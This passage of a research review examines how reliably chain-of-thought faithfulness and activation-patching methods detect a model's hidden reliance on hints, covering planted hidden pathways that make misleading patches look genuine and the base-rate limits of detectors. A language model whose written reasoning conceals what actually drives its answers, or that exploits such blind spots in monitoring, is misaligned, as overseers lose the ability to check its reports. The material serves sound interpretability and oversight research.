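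The unlearning scores also depend on the learning rate. In trials of Gemma on one set of science questions, without hints, doubling the rate raised the share of "faithful" traces from 27% to 80%, while the share of other questions that kept their answers fell from 96.5% to 88.6%. Even the lower rate therefore changes about 3.5% of answers by accident. If each step independently carried that risk, a ten-step trace would have a 30% chance of counting as faithful even if none of its steps were relevant.

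*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* suggests that many traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because the chance of at least one trace mentioning the professor rose steeply as more traces were sampled, to nearly 90% with 16 traces for Gemma. But a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its traces would reach 89% with 16 traces through repeated sampling alone, and the other 87% of its traces would be no more complete. The version published in 2026 draws the safer conclusion that missing hint words alone don't prove a trace unfaithful.

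Metrics can also be compared through training. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) optimises a model for one metric and checks whether others improve. It finds that metrics which edit the trace and those which edit the parameters are "related but asymmetric". Even perfect agreement would be limited evidence that the metrics are accurate, because they could all miss the same cases.

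### Does the test change what it measures?

All of these methods except the hint test interfere with the model. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker et al., 2026) argues that the interference can change how the model reaches its answer.

In one experiment, researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers step by step. In a line such as "511 + 30 =", they changed 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641 or the original 541. Averaged over five kinds of step, the model followed the altered number only 39.3% of the time. When the researchers let it continue freely, it explicitly corrected the planted error in 44 of 60 traces. The model may normally use the written number and stop using it only when it looks wrong, so the low rate doesn't establish that the written steps often play no part.

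To test this, Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other addition problems and forced it to use those patterns on the altered problems. If the model avoids a suspicious number by attending elsewhere, this should stop it from doing so.

| Attention pattern during the edited step | Model follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Copied from other runs with an edit | 14.7% |
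| Copied from other runs without an edit | 73.3% |

The second row shows that the effect appears only when the forced pattern comes from undisturbed runs. An ordinary edit would therefore have badly understated how much this step matters. The result concerns one step of one simple task, though a few other steps gave similar results, most of them weaker. Freezing attention is also an intervention, so 73.3% isn't a pure measurement of normal behaviour.

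Substitution tests are open to the same objection when a model distrusts the false value.

The opposite error occurs when a patch opens a route that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such cases by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways do nothing on the test prompts, but some patches activate them. Switching the pathways off shows which patches produced the expected answer only because of them.

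Liu and Chen show that normal-looking activations are weak evidence that an edit did not interfere with the model, though this is a common reply to the charge of interference. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, found that steering, patching and adding noise all kept activations within their natural range of variation. On Liu and Chen's task about choosing "he" or "she", distance from the nearest natural activation identified misleading patches with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing, because the misleading patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were.

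*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* makes a better argument by comparing edits at one token with edits at the next, which serves as a control. Both disturbed the activations by a similar amount, but they had markedly different effects on the model's stated confidence. General disruption can't easily explain that difference, although a hidden pathway specific to the first token could.

Liu and Chen propose holding neurons later in the network within the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the patch's effect disappears. This method identified misleading patches well, scoring 0.82 to 1.00, when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version helped in most of those cases.

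Using several kinds of patch is another safeguard, provided that they don't share a weakness. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied on out-of-range neurons. This is encouraging for plain activation patching, but the same check catches at most 2.6% of planted cases where each neuron stays in range. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports a similar limit in its tests of a planted cue with a known effect, since they can't detect a pathway that requires coordinated changes at several positions.

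Patches found by an optimiser need more caution. When Liu and Chen used one to find a direction that changes the pronoun, 81 to 100% of its successes went mostly through planted pathways with out-of-range neurons. Testing on held-out prompts guards against a direction that only fits the training examples, but it doesn't expose a hidden pathway, because the pathway can work just as well on new prompts. Liu and Chen tested their patches on held-out pairs and still found these false successes.

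Experimenters can also check that the model's output remains sensible after an edit. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) interprets an edit only if the model still replies "True" or "False". Its main edit shifted the next-token distribution by 0.11 nats, which the paper treats as mild, while random edits barely shifted it. In the running example, the suggestion's whole effect is a KL divergence of 0.017 nats. A shift about six times as large could easily hide that effect, so the comparison with random edits matters more than whether the output looks intact.

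### When real cases are rare

A method can pass all these checks and still be wrong about most of the cases it flags. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a judge model agreed with human readers on 80 of 100 traces about whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. The readers found an acknowledgement in only about 16 traces, so a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with them on about 84. The judge model caught 5 of the acknowledgements and reported 9 that the readers did not find.

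The same thing can happen with silent reliance. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 agreeing cases with a method that detects 80% of real reliance and has a 5% false-alarm rate. How far to trust a positive result depends on how common real reliance is:

| Cases with real reliance | Detected | False alarms | Share of positives that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
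| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 300 | 240 | 35 | 87% |

In the second row, the researcher would report 65 cases of hidden influence, each significant at the usual 5% level, and three quarters of them would be wrong. The overall rate is easier to correct than the individual verdicts:

rate of reliance = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%, the correct figure. But the researcher has to measure the false-alarm rate, for example by blocking access to the suggestion. If 1,000 blocked cases produce 50 alarms, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.6% to 6.4%. The estimate of reliance then ranges from about 0.2% to 3.7%, even before allowing for chance variation in the 65 flags or error in the detection rate.

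If the errors were independent, a second test of the 65 flagged cases would flag about 13 of the 16 real ones again but only two or three of the 49 false ones, so about 84% of the remaining positives would be real. The actual improvement depends on what causes the false alarms. In experiments by Mohammad and colleagues, more than 80% of the instability in detectors' verdicts came from the random seed, which sets a run's random draws. Repeating the test with new seeds reduces errors of that kind. But if a suggestion sets off false alarms because of its wording, it will do so every time, and the second test has to use different wording or a different method.
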